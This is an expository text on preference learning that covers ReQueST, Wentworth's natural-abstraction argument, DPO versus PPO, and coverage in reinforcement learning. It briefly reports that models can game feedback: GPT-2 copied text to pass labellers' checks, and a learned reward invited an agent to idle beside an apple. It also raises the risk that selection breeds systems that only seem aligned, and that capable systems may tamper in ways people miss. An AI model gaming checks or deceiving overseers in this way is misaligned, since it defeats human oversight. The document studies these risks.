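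A better test would keep the feedback the same and change what the model had learned beforehand. Ziegler and colleagues came close to this when they tuned two versions of GPT-2 on 60,000 human choices each, one straight from pretraining and one first fine-tuned on human-written summaries. The feedback wasn't identical, because labellers judged each model's own summaries. The version fine-tuned on summaries copied much less, using whole sentences from the source 6% of the time for Reddit posts and 30% for news, and it shared more wording with the human-written summaries. But only 11 of 30 of its Reddit summaries and 20 of 30 of its news summaries were accurate, and labellers preferred the other version's summaries for 80% of Reddit posts and 74% of news articles. The starting point affected what the model learned from the same amount of feedback, but more preparation didn't make it better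 in every way.

The GRAM experiments, described earlier, isolate the effect of learning without labels more directly, but they added unlabelled training to a reward model that was already pretrained. They therefore measure the benefit of a little extra unlabelled training, not of pretraining as a whole. The example of random text suggests that a policy without pretraining would never write anything worth labelling. If so, no ratio of label counts could express the full benefit of pretraining.

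### Imagining behaviour before trying it

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) uses the same order of stages to control agents in games and simulations. Its method, ReQueST, first fits a generative model of an environment, without asking anyone what is good or bad, and then uses the model to generate hypothetical behaviour for people to judge.

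The generative model assigns a probability to a trajectory τ, which is a sequence of states s and actions a:

p(τ) ∝ p(s₀) × p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

This has the same form as the probability of a text, except that each step predicts the next state from the current state and action. The factors after the first make up the dynamics model. Reddy and colleagues trained the generative model by maximum likelihood on trajectories from random behaviour.

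In the second stage, ReQueST searches for imagined trajectories that would be useful to ask about, by maximising

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

J measures how informative a trajectory would be, and λ sets how realistic it has to be. The second term works similarly to the KL penalty in RLHF. ReQueST uses four versions of J, which favor trajectories with the highest predicted reward, the lowest predicted reward, the most uncertain predicted reward, or the least similarity to earlier data. In a car-racing game, the highest-scoring trajectories showed the car following the road and the lowest-scoring ones showed it leaving the road as fast as possible. The user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and the reward model learns from the labels. An agent then plans its actions using the reward model and the dynamics model. The dynamics model is separate from the user's preferences, so developers can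 reuse it for other tasks.

Pretraining a generative model lets people warn an agent about a danger before the agent encounters it. Reddy and colleagues tested this in a small map with a goal and a trap. During training, the agent started far from the trap, and with methods that collected feedback only on real behaviour, it never learned about the trap. When the agent started near the trap in testing, it failed 75% of the time with those methods. With ReQueST, the reward model identified every unsafe position and the agent never entered the trap.

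The users in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers wrote the map's dynamics model by hand, so the result shows what is possible with a good model but not how easily an agent could learn one. In the racing game they used a learned model, and ReQueST again did better than asking users about real behaviour. But when they tested the reward models under the same starting conditions as in training, ReQueST did no better than the other methods and sometimes did worse. Its advantage on the map came from asking about situations that the training environment rarely produced.

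The first stage is not necessarily safe, because random exploration can cause accidents. Reddy and colleagues argue that one model can support many later tasks, so the first stage doesn't have to be repeated for each. They also suggest learning from safe demonstrations by experts.

### Testing the method with people

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues took up that suggestion in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022). Contractors explored a simulated 3D arena while trying to avoid danger, and the researchers trained a dynamics model to predict what the agent would see next. Another contractor then watched clips generated by the model and drew a curve under each, rating how good the situation was at every moment from −1 to 1.

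Most of the human effort went into the first stage, which involved no ratings. Exploration took 160 person-hours, while the judgments took 10. People had to produce the data for this stage, whereas text for pretraining a language model already exists in huge quantities. The agent's performance levelled off after roughly 250 of the 700 curves, but the dynamics model's predictions kept improving with more exploration.

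In one version of the arena, the agent could fall off the edge while collecting apples. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement learning, which had over 900 even in the best case. All the falls during ReQueST training were mistakes by the contractors. When the researchers removed every trajectory with a fall and repeated the process, the finished agent was about as safe. It could learn to avoid the edge without examples of falls because the contractors had marked positions near the edge as bad.

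The safer agent was less skilled, eating two of the three apples on average. An agent acting at random ate one, and ordinary reinforcement learning, which had access to the true reward, ate all three. The curves also measured distance to the nearest apple, so an agent would have scored highest by standing beside one forever, and Rahtz and colleagues had to add a hand-written bonus for eating.

They also tried the simpler labels from the original ReQueST, with poor results. As with random text, people can only give feedback on what the generator produces, and only about 10 of the first 500 imagined clips showed the agent eating an apple, so the reward model had very few examples of success.

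In another version, the distance between two blocks determined the reward signal. The ordinary agent learned to push them apart and largely ignored the apples. ReQueST, which took its reward from the learned model instead, was the only method that could do the task.

### When the imagined world is wrong

People who judge imagined behaviour rely on the dynamics model. If it shows solid floor where there is really a cliff, they would reasonably approve of walking there, and more labels on the same pictures wouldn't reveal the mistake. The agent would then plan with the same faulty model.

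Small errors also build up. If the model had a 1% chance of losing track of the edge at each step, it would still be right 61% of the time after 50 steps, but only 37% of the time after 100. Rahtz and colleagues reduced this problem by training the model to predict many steps ahead. Their agent simulated 128 random plans of 100 steps, chose the one with the highest predicted reward, carried out its first 50 steps and planned again.

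Some dangers are also hard to learn about from safe exploration. A robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe the moment it opens its hand, so there are no nearly unsafe states to mark as bad. Rahtz and colleagues suggest letting the robot drop plastic cups first, hoping the model will apply what it learns to porcelain. They also note that ReQueST requires people to recognise danger when they see it, and people may not recognise subtle tampering by more capable systems.

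### Could a few labels pick out human values?

The alignment researcher John Wentworth takes the case for pretraining much further in *Alignment By Default* (2020). He suggests that if a model can learn a concept such as happiness from unlabelled data, and then needs only a few labels to pick it out, the same might be true of human values in general.

A model could predict a person's behavior well and still make their values hard to locate. A simulation of every molecule in a person, for example, would contain all the information about that person's values, but nobody would know where to find it. Neural networks, however, often represent complicated things simply. A single neuron or a direction in the network's activity may correspond to "tree", although nobody trained the network specifically to represent that concept.

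Wentworth thinks this happens because "tree" is a natural abstraction, a concept that summarises the information about a thing that helps predict events far away from it. The exact position of each molecule in a tree makes no predictable difference a mile away, so a network with limited capacity can save space by keeping only the summary. He expects human values to be part of a similar summary of people, and gives a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive models will represent those values simply.

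After pretraining, a second model could learn from labels how to use the generative model's representation. Human judgments are only a proxy for what people value, and they are very noisy. A model that already has a good concept of human values might learn to predict the judgments from that concept more easily than it could learn exactly how the labellers made them.

This only works if the labels are good enough to point to human values but not so detailed that the model learns the labelling process instead. Wentworth warns that no such middle ground may exist. Labels can teach the wrong thing, as when GPT-2 learned to satisfy labellers' quick checks by copying text instead of writing good summaries. But GPT-2 may have had a poor concept of a good summary, so this doesn't show that a better model would fail in the same way. A related worry is that a model asked for the truth might learn to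 imitate what people believe.

Even if a model represents human values simply, Wentworth gives only a 10–20% chance that training will make a system use that representation. He gives the whole path about a 10% chance of working in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. He most expects it to fail because developers will keep the systems that seem to behave well, and so select for seeming to behave well. Nothing in the process would detect the deception, and nobody could be sure that the process had worked. He still finds the possibility important because a system that really used a correct model of human values could help design its successors without compounding small errors in those values.

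Wentworth later said that his 70% estimate covered the things people care about, together with the general idea of natural abstractions. He raised it to at least 85%, but was less certain that human values themselves are a natural abstraction. A model might understand health, friendship and fairness without having a single concept of how to weigh them against each other. Another objection is that the boundaries of a concept like "good" depend partly on the minds of the people who use it. A system with a different kind of mind could predict the outside world well and still draw those boundaries elsewhere.

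The reward models built on Llama and Gemma also give some reason for caution, because they ranked values differently even after training on the same comparisons. But those tests measured which words a model scored highly, and a model could have a good concept of what people value without using it to assign scores.

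## Is a separate reward model needed, or can the policy be trained on comparisons directly?

Training a policy with PPO means keeping several large networks in memory and sampling new responses throughout. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train the policy on the same comparisons with a single loss, very similar to the one for a reward model. Their method, DPO, requires much less memory and computation. It was supposed to give the same result as RLHF, but RLHF has often done better in later experiments.

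### Deriving DPO

The formula for the best policy, π*(y|x) = π0(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), turns scores into a policy. Rafailov and colleagues solve it for the score instead. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x) / π0(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The first term compares how likely the best policy and the reference model are to give the response. The second is the same for every response to a prompt. Nobody can compute it, but the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so it cancels. Putting the difference into the reward model's loss, with the policy in training, π, in place of π*, gives the DPO loss:

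loss = −log σ(β log[π(y_w|x) / π0(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / π0(y_l|x)])

A language model can compute each of these probabilities for a given text, so training needs no sampling or reinforcement learning. The quantity β log(π/π0), which Rafailov and colleagues call an implicit reward, replaces the score.

Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.02 and the rejected one 0.04. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so both implicit rewards are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training swaps the two probabilities, then at β = 0.1 the implicit rewards become 0.07 and −0.07, and the loss falls only to 0.63. Matching labellers who choose the preferred answer 73% of the time takes an implicit reward difference of 1, so the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected one's has to grow to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times its starting value.

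Each training step raises the log probability of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one. As in reward model training, pairs that the implicit rewards rank wrongly get more weight. Rafailov and colleagues found that the policy could degenerate without this weighting. They also proved that, under mild assumptions, any set of scores matches some policy's implicit rewards up to a constant for each prompt, so the change of variables loses nothing. A particular network may still be unable to represent that policy.

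### What DPO drops and what it keeps

DPO drops the reward model but keeps the pretrained model. The policy starts from the pretrained model's weights, usually after supervised fine-tuning, and a frozen copy serves as the reference model, π0. In the standard recipe, the reference model also generates the responses that people compare, but developers often reuse public comparisons of other models' responses. When the model that generated those responses isn't available, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a model on the preferred responses so that the reference model is closer to the data.

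Some variants, including ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) and SimPO, also drop the reference model (*From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, 2026). This saves memory and prevents a badly calibrated reference model from distorting the loss. But the policy still starts from pretrained weights, so these methods don't remove the first stage either.

DPO did better than PPO in its first tests. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries above human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO, and people comparing the two methods directly chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time. In a simpler test, GPT-2 completed film reviews and a classifier supplied the true score for positive sentiment. DPO scored higher than PPO at every KL divergence, even when PPO was trained on the true score.

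### Responses that nobody compared

Ordinary DPO is an offline method, because its training responses are fixed in advance. In RLHF, the reward model learns from a fixed set of comparisons, but the policy then generates new responses for the reward model to score, so policy optimisation is online. Some versions of DPO fall between the two. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes one in which a second copy of the policy generates the responses and receives the latest weights every s steps. At s = 1 the method is fully online.

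Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, explain why it can matter that offline DPO never samples from the policy. The DPO loss depends on the odds between the two responses in a pair, not on their total probability. Suppose a reference model gives answers A and B about half the time each, and a string of nonsense once in a million times. Labellers have compared only A and B, and they choose A 73% of the time. At β = 1, the best policy gives A 73% of the time and B 27%. A policy that gives A 36.5% of the time, B 13.5% and the nonsense 50% has the same loss, because it keeps the same odds between A and B. Its KL divergence from the reference model is 6.3, compared with 0.11 for the best policy. PPO would sample the nonsense and penalise it.

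Song and colleagues prove that DPO's worst-case guarantee requires global coverage, which means that no possible policy gives any response more than C times the probability that the reference model gives it. Because a policy could always give the reference model's rarest response, C must be at least the number of possible responses. GPT-2's vocabulary allows more than 10¹¹² passages of 24 tokens. RLHF needs the limit to hold only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model, so C can be far smaller. The RLHF result assumes that the reward model's scores are bounded, and RLHF would also fail if the reward model gave nonsense an enormous score.

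DPO usually does much better than the worst case because networks generalise. Suppose labellers prefer answers that cite one source to answers that cite none. A network that learns to favour citations may give more probability to answers with two sources, which nobody compared, and less to both kinds that the labellers compared. Song and colleagues use a similar example to explain why DPO often lowers the probability of preferred and rejected responses together, and why this can be an improvement.

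They also tested a remedy called HyPO, which adds a KL penalty to DPO. The penalty is measured on fresh samples from the policy, which need no labels. On Reddit summaries with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the win rate as judged by GPT-4 rose from 44.4% for DPO to 50.5% for HyPO, and the KL divergence fell from 69 to 49. With Llama 3 8B Instruct trained on UltraFeedback, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of chat responses, rose from 28.4% to 30.7%. HyPO's win rate on summaries remained below PPO's, so the missing penalty explains only part of the difference between DPO and PPO.

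### Why would a reward model help?

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that it's odd for the reward model to help at all, since it learns about people's preferences only from the comparisons. Processing data can lose information about its source but can't add any, a result in information theory called the data-processing inequality. Sampling new responses doesn't add human judgments either, because the reward model labels them.

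Swamy and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, training with a separate reward model and training directly on comparisons give the same policy. They first leave out the reference model and replace the KL penalty with a reward for variety. They assume that both methods find the exact optimum and that the reward model can express the same scores as the policy, whose score for a response is the sum of the response's log token probabilities. The result holds for any number of comparisons and any choice of responses. With a reference model, RLHF and DPO are equivalent if, in addition, the network can represent the best of all possible policies.

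To find out what breaks the equivalence, they trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO for both an offline and an online version. The offline version learned from the human comparisons. For the online version, they first trained a reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same fine-tuned model. They then sampled 25 summaries of each post, paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring, and trained the policy on those pairs with the same settings.

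With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version won by roughly 10 to 12 percentage points, and its lead stayed about the same when the researchers used smaller fractions of the data. A round of online training without any new human judgments also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO.

Both versions took the same number of training steps and used the same kind of penalty for leaving the reference model, so these factors don't explain the difference. The researchers also tested whether extra samples simply made the optimum easier to find. If so, more prompts should have helped, but nearly tripling the training set barely changed the win rate. To test whether reward models benefit more than policies from comparisons of many different models' responses, the researchers built a narrower dataset from one model's summaries, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. Online training from the fine-tuned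 model now only matched offline DPO, but an online round after offline DPO still helped.

Ordinary reward models also predicted held-out choices better than policies used as reward models, and DPO's implicit rewards did worst. When the researchers used each to pick the best of N summaries, the ranking was the same for large N. The reward model had therefore learned more from the same comparisons, despite having the same starting weights and almost the same architecture.

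### Checking an answer and writing one

Swamy and colleagues think the reward model has an easier task than the policy, because it is a verifier that judges finished answers, while the policy is a generator that has to produce them. In a maze, for example, checking that a path reaches the exit without crossing a wall is easier than choosing the right turn at every junction. Learning the verifier may therefore take fewer examples, even when both networks are the same size, because trained networks tend to find simple solutions where they exist. Policy optimisation then trains the policy to score well under the simple verifier. In effect, the two-stage method searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple verifier, whereas offline DPO searches among all policies.

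The difference comes from writing one token at a time. Suppose a correct final answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and a response can open in two ways. After the first opening the base model finishes correctly 90% of the time, and after the second 10% of the time. A reward model can ignore the opening and check the final answer. At β = 1, though, the best policy has to multiply the odds of the first opening by

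(0.9e + 0.1) / (0.1e + 0.9) = 2.17

This factor depends on how the base model tends to continue after each opening. The policy has to learn this from the comparisons under DPO, but in online training it can sample responses with both openings and have them scored.

If this explanation is right, online training should lose its advantage when checking is no easier than writing. Swamy and colleagues found that online training added at most about 1 percentage point when the summaries were two words long. In another test, they scored summaries by their overlap with a particular human-written summary. A perfect verifier would have to know that summary and could therefore copy it out. Online training gave no improvement in this case. They also found that reward models much smaller than the policy chose among its summaries almost as well as larger ones did, which suggests that judging summaries is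 fairly simple.

This evidence is good but not conclusive. A reward model can't infer the wording of a human summary it hasn't seen, so its scores in the overlap test were probably poor. Almost any theory predicts that poor scores won't help. The two-word test also used GPT-4o's preferences instead of people's. Swamy and colleagues expect the advantage to vanish with unlimited comparisons, but it didn't shrink as they added data. They conclude that their dataset is far too small to show it shrinking. Nobody has directly measured how complex the two tasks are, and the experiments cover only one kind of writing.

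### When a network can't represent its target

The equivalence proofs also assume that the networks are flexible enough. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the networks aren't, assuming unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation. It judges each policy by its true average score minus the KL penalty.

| | Reward model can represent the true scores | Reward model can't |
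|---|---|---|
| **Policy network can represent the best policy** | RLHF and DPO do equally well | DPO does at least as well, and sometimes better |
| **Policy network can't** | RLHF does at least as well, and sometimes better | Either can do better |

If only the reward model is too limited, RLHF optimises the wrong scores, while DPO avoids this by fitting the policy directly to the comparisons. If only the policy is too limited, RLHF optimises the right scores and finds the best policy the network can represent, while DPO finds the policy that best fits the comparisons, which may be a different one. Online sampling doesn't always fix this, and Shi and colleagues give a case where online DPO does no better than offline DPO. If both networks are limited in the same way, RLHF and offline DPO perform equally well, but online DPO can outperform both.

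Shi and colleagues argue that a policy is more likely than a reward model of the same size to be too limited for its task, because the policy has to learn how the score depends on every token and on the base model's likely continuations. This would explain why InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model was good enough for a 175-billion-parameter policy.

Shi and colleagues also find that reward models have an advantage when data are limited, even if both networks can represent their targets. In their example, answers have two tokens and only k of d features affect the score. With n comparisons, a reward model's error can shrink in proportion to (k log d)/n, while DPO's can shrink no faster than d/n, because its target also depends on the base model and so involves many more features. If 10 of 4,096 features matter, DPO's rate is about 50 times larger, ignoring constants. But they cite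 a study in which a good reward model used 4.2% to 7.5% of its features, which would make DPO's rate only 1.6 to 2.9 times larger. Their lower limit for DPO also requires n to be at least roughly d², or about 17 million comparisons for 4,096 features.

Their experiments used GPT-2 Large, with an existing reward model for harmlessness as the true score. When they froze half of the policy's layers and gave RLHF the true score, RLHF did better than online DPO. When they trained the whole policy but only the last part of the reward model, online DPO did better. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, reward models learned the preferences better than DPO did as the data became scarcer. These results fit the theory, but the researchers imposed the limits themselves. Nobody knows which case in the table best describes a large assistant.

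### How large is the difference in practice?

Shi and colleagues suggest that PPO performed worse than DPO in the original DPO paper because its reward model was weak. A weak reward model can't be the whole reason, since PPO also performed worse in the film-review test when it had the true score. How developers run PPO also matters a lot. According to Shi and colleagues, a 2024 study by Xu and others found that PPO consistently beat DPO on benchmarks once it used large batches, normalised its training signal and gradually updated the reference model.

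The comparison in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) also favours PPO. GPT-4 judged responses from policies trained on HH-RLHF. PPO won 42% of the time, DPO won 30%, and the rest were ties, so PPO won 58% of the comparisons that had a winner. The lead is clear but comes from one dataset and one AI judge.

The choice of data may matter more than the choice of method. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a 2024 study by Ivison and others in which better preference data improved results by 8%, while using PPO instead of DPO improved them by 2.5%. It estimates that training with PPO costs four to eight times as much, and recommends PPO mainly when the comparisons cover few kinds of response or when the policy has to find answers unlike those in the data. It recommends SimPO for most developers.

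Results for one direct method may not apply to another, or even to the same method in a larger model. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared 20 variants of DPO under identical conditions and found that their ranking changed between 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The controlled experiments by Swamy, Shi and their colleagues used models far smaller than current assistants, so all these results warrant caution.

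Developers can also use more than one method. Swamy and colleagues got further improvement from a reward model after DPO had finished, and Olmo 3's developers used DPO before reinforcement learning with program-checked rewards.

### What each method inherits from the base model

In DPO, the base model affects the policy through the starting weights and through the reference model π0 in the loss. At the optimum, DPO follows the same log-odds rule as RLHF, so a false answer that π0 favours keeps its advantage unless the comparisons count against it. ORPO and SimPO remove π0 from the loss, so this rule doesn't apply to them, but they still start from the same weights.

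The fixed comparisons also influence the policy, because labellers could only choose among responses that some model had already written. When developers reuse a public dataset, those responses may come from several other models, each with its own tendencies and mistakes. DPO then relies on the policy network to generalise from those pairs to everything else the policy might write.

Methods that use a reward model inherit all of this, as well as whatever the reward model learned in pretraining. For example, a policy optimised against a reward model built on Llama could pick up that model's leaning towards "freedom". Online DPO uses DPO's loss, but its policy could also pick up such leanings if a reward model ranks the new samples.

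Sharing a reward model may also make different policies more alike, as may have happened in the PPO runs by Murthy and colleagues. The policies would become more alike by picking up the reward model's biases, including any from its pretraining.

Online training can extend the comparisons to responses that labellers never saw, but only if the policy generates them. If the base model almost never gives a good answer, the reward model may never score one.

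## Can the second stage produce answers that the pretrained model almost never gives?

In the bridge example, the reference model gives the year with a source once in a thousand answers, while the best policy at β = 0.25 does so 90% of the time. The formula for the best policy doesn't explain how training gets there. Policy optimisation can only reward responses that the policy writes, and a response with probability p turns up about once in every 1/p attempts. The chance of seeing it at least once in K attempts is

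1 − (1 − p)^K

For p = 0.001, that is 1.6% with 16 attempts and 63% with 1,000.

Most research on this problem uses a program to check each answer and assign a reward, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training algorithm, samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. If every response fails, every reward equals the average, so the policy learns nothing from the group about how to succeed.

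### The coverage profile

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, propose a measure of how well a pretrained model prepares for this kind of search. They draw a response y from the data distribution, π_D, and compare its probability there with its probability under the model:

Cov_N = P[π_D(y|x) / π0(y|x) ≥ N]

The coverage profile is the probability that the model underweights a response drawn from the data by a factor of N or more. Lower values are better. Suppose 80% of the solutions to a problem in the data use algebra and 20% use a diagram, while 99.8% of the model's solutions use algebra and 0.2% use a diagram. The model underweights diagrams by a factor of 100, so the coverage profile is 0.2 for any N up to 100 and zero above that.

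The measure matters for best-of-N because a model that underweights a response by a factor of less than N needs at most about N times as many samples to produce it. Chen and colleagues prove that, with on the order of N samples and a correct score, best-of-N falls short of a comparison policy by roughly that policy's coverage profile. Good coverage is therefore necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to work. They say the link to reinforcement learning is less well understood, but they expect reinforcement learning to need some form of coverage too.

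The data also have to contain good answers. If only 10% of the responses in the data are correct, a given gap in coverage can reduce accuracy by up to ten times as much as it would if all of them were correct, because the whole gap may fall on the correct responses.

### Why a better predictor can have worse coverage

Pretraining minimises cross-entropy, which equals the KL divergence between the data and the model plus a constant that doesn't depend on the model. The KL divergence is the average of log(π_D/π0), so it can be small even when a few values of log(π_D/π0) are very large.

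Suppose one model gives every response in the data a third of its correct probability and puts the rest on nonsense. Its KL divergence is log 3, or 1.10. A second model gives 95% of responses the correct probability but makes the other 5% a million times too unlikely. Its KL divergence is 0.69, so it is the better predictor. But drawing a few samples is enough to make up for the first model's mistakes, while the second model will almost never produce that 5%.

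KL divergence can also make a model look worse than it is. If an outcome occurs once in a thousand cases but does not appear in the training data, a model fitted by maximum likelihood may give it zero probability. The KL divergence is then infinite, even though the model misses only 0.1% of cases.

Long texts make the problem worse, because the KL divergence of a whole text tends to grow with its length. Chen and colleagues prove that Cov_N is at most the KL divergence divided by (log N − 1). With a divergence of 0.01 per token, a 1,000-token answer has a total divergence of 10, and the bound guarantees a coverage profile of at most 0.1 only if N is at least about 10⁴⁴. Next-token prediction usually does much better than this guarantee. When Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph-reasoning task, the final KL divergence grew in proportion to the length of the answer, but the coverage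 profile didn't depend on length.

In the same experiments, KL divergence kept improving throughout training, while coverage sometimes got worse. For small N, the two measures predicted the success of best-of-N about equally well, but for large N the coverage profile was the better predictor. The checkpoint with the lowest KL divergence could therefore be worse for repeated sampling than another checkpoint.

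Nobody knows the true probabilities in real data, so developers can't calculate the coverage profile directly. They usually measure pass@k instead, the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct.

### How many successes does training need?

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on 9 million simulated puzzle games. In a typical game, the player must open a chest with a key or a hammer. The key normally works four times out of five, but in a few games the lock has changed and only the hammer works. After two failures with the key, the hammer is the better choice. Because the researchers wrote the games, they could control how often the models saw a player switch to the hammer at that point, from once in 23 decisions to once in 23,000.

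They then trained the models with GRPO for 102,400 attempts per run. When the switch had appeared once in 23 decisions in the games, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned it. When it had appeared once in 232 decisions or less often, none of 90 runs learned it. Training even cut the base model's small probability for the hammer by a quarter to a half, because it kept rewarding the key.

Before training, the researchers estimated how many groups would contain at least one attempt that switched to the hammer and won. This estimate predicted the results well across 400 runs. With about 10 such groups, one run in ten learned to switch. With 35, half did, and with 80, nine in ten. The total number of attempts was a worse predictor, because a second success in the same group adds little. With the same total, 9 of 10 runs succeeded with groups of 4, but only 1 of 10 with groups of 256.

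A behaviour that looks impossible to learn may therefore only need more training. At one level of rarity where every run had failed, 15 of 20 runs succeeded when given four or eight times as much training, almost exactly as the estimate predicted. Success on some problems also helped on others. One run never tried the hammer on one of the nine test obstacles, but its probability of switching there still rose by 93 percentage points. So the relevant p is the probability of a useful kind of behaviour across all the training prompts, which can be much higher than the probability of one particular answer.

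These models had at most 85 million parameters and used a vocabulary of 108 words. The threshold of 35 groups applies only to this game and training method, and even there it changed with the learning rate and the KL penalty.

### Planting and suppressing an answer

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on ordinary pretrained models in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. They first fine-tuned one copy of each model to produce the film quotation "life is like a box of chocolates you never know what youre gonna get" more often, and another copy to avoid it. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for producing the quotation. The table gives the probability of the quotation before and after reinforcement learning, based on 10,000 samples.

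| Model | Quotation planted | Unmodified | Quotation suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.8% → 99.6% | 3.5% → 99.9% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.0% → 98.7% | 0.5% → 10.0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 8.0% → 92.5% | 0.3% → 0.7% | 0% → 0% |

The largest model was no better than the others at finding a quotation it never produced. When the starting probability was 0.5%, training had some effect but hadn't finished, so a longer run might have succeeded. Qwen2-7B started at 3.5% and made no visible progress for 40 steps, then learned the quotation.

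### Does reinforcement learning only sharpen a model?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable, an effect called sharpening. Much of the case for sharpening comes from a 2025 paper by Yue and others, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* The paper compared pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, before and after training with program-checked rewards. The trained models did much better with one attempt per problem, but the base models often caught up when allowed many, according to Qu's *Primitives and Paths* (2026).

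Suppose a base model solves one problem 60% of the time and another 2% of the time. Training raises the first rate to 95% but lowers the second to 0.1%. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 31% to 48%. With 256 attempts per problem, however, the average chance of solving a problem at least once is 99.7% for the base model and only 61% for the trained model.

*ProRL*, a 2025 paper by Liu and others, argues that longer reinforcement learning extends what a model can solve. It also compares the base and trained models by pass@k, and reports tasks on which the trained model succeeded but the base model failed no matter how many attempts it had.

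Both findings can be true, because a test with a limited number of attempts can't distinguish a rare answer from an impossible one. A base model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has only a 2.5% chance of solving it at least once in 256. A long training run may sample far more than 256 responses across similar problems, find a few successes and reinforce them. The trained model would then appear to have a new ability, even though the base model already gave the answer a small probability. The puzzle experiments support this explanation, since runs learned some behaviour only with a larger budget.

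The two papers do not conflict, because Yue and others studied particular models and training runs and did not show that training can never improve pass@k at large k. Qu cites a 2026 study by Bansal and others in which reinforcement learning applied directly to pretraining checkpoints improved results even with many attempts, while supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning tended to sharpen the model.

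Pass@k can also overstate a base model's ability. With four options, 16 random guesses have a 99% chance of including the right answer at least once. Yue and others therefore checked the reasoning behind a sample of the base models' correct answers.

### Having the parts but not the whole

Qu argues that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the base model can already do. If the model sometimes produces complete solutions, reinforcement learning can make them more common. If it can do each step but never combines them, there may be nothing to reward. If it can't do some of the steps, it probably needs other training first.

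To test this, Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying both in that order to 40717 gives 07174 and then 37174. The models performed each operation almost perfectly but had never seen the two combined. They solved none of 150 test problems that required both, even with 64 attempts each.

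Reinforcement learning left the two Qwen models at zero, but the third model, Google's Gemma 3 1B, improved to 48%. According to its training logs, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. It therefore had a few successes to learn from, although none had appeared in the test.

Demonstrations fixed the problem for the other two models. After 100 examples of combined operations, Qwen3-1.7B solved test problems on 6% of attempts, and reinforcement learning raised this to 45%. The share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts (pass@64) also rose, from 18% to 48%, so reinforcement learning helped even with problems that the model had usually failed to solve in 64 attempts. After 300 examples, it started at 75% and reached 99%, and most of the improvement was in single attempts, as expected under the sharpening account.

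Testing the steps separately was a less useful predictor. Some models that learned only the first operation on its own, and then saw 300 combined examples, still failed almost every test of the second operation alone. Yet they sometimes used it correctly within a complete solution, and reinforcement learning raised their success rate from below 1% to between 17% and 40%. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't show that testing the steps improves predictions beyond checking for complete solutions.

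### Rewarding the whole answer or each step

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove that finding rare answers can require a very large number of reward checks. They assume that each prompt has one correct response of L tokens, that only a fully correct response earns a reward, and that the model learns weights on top of fixed features. If the base model gives the correct response a probability of at least α, the number of checks grows roughly in proportion to 1/α.

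The prompts with the worst coverage determine how low the overall error can go. Suppose a base model gives the correct response at least 1% of the time on 90% of prompts, but does no better than random guessing on the rest. Reducing the error to about 10% takes a number of checks proportional to 100. Reducing it much further may take a number proportional to k^L, where k is the number of possible tokens and L is the length of the answer in tokens. Even with 10 possible tokens and a 20-token answer, k^L is 10²⁰.

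The researchers call this the base model barrier, and prove that no algorithm that can only sample from the base model and check whole answers can do much better in the worst case. A different pretraining method doesn't avoid the barrier unless it uses so many examples that the base model is already accurate. But the worst case uses features and prompts chosen to make learning hard. In practice, success on some prompts may help on others, as it did in the puzzle game.

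If the model gets feedback after every token on whether the answer is still correct, it can search for one token at a time. The worst-case number of attempts is then roughly proportional to L × k, or 200 in the example instead of 10²⁰.

Clay and colleagues tested this idea on models that had learned little from all-or-nothing rewards. For the film quotation, they gave a higher reward when the model's text needed fewer edits to match the target. Qwen3-1.7B then produced the quotation nearly 50% of the time, compared with 10% before. In a second test, they used a problem from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and had another model give credit for five steps of the known solution. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's success rate rose from 3.9% to 92.2%, compared with 10.2% when only the final answer counted.

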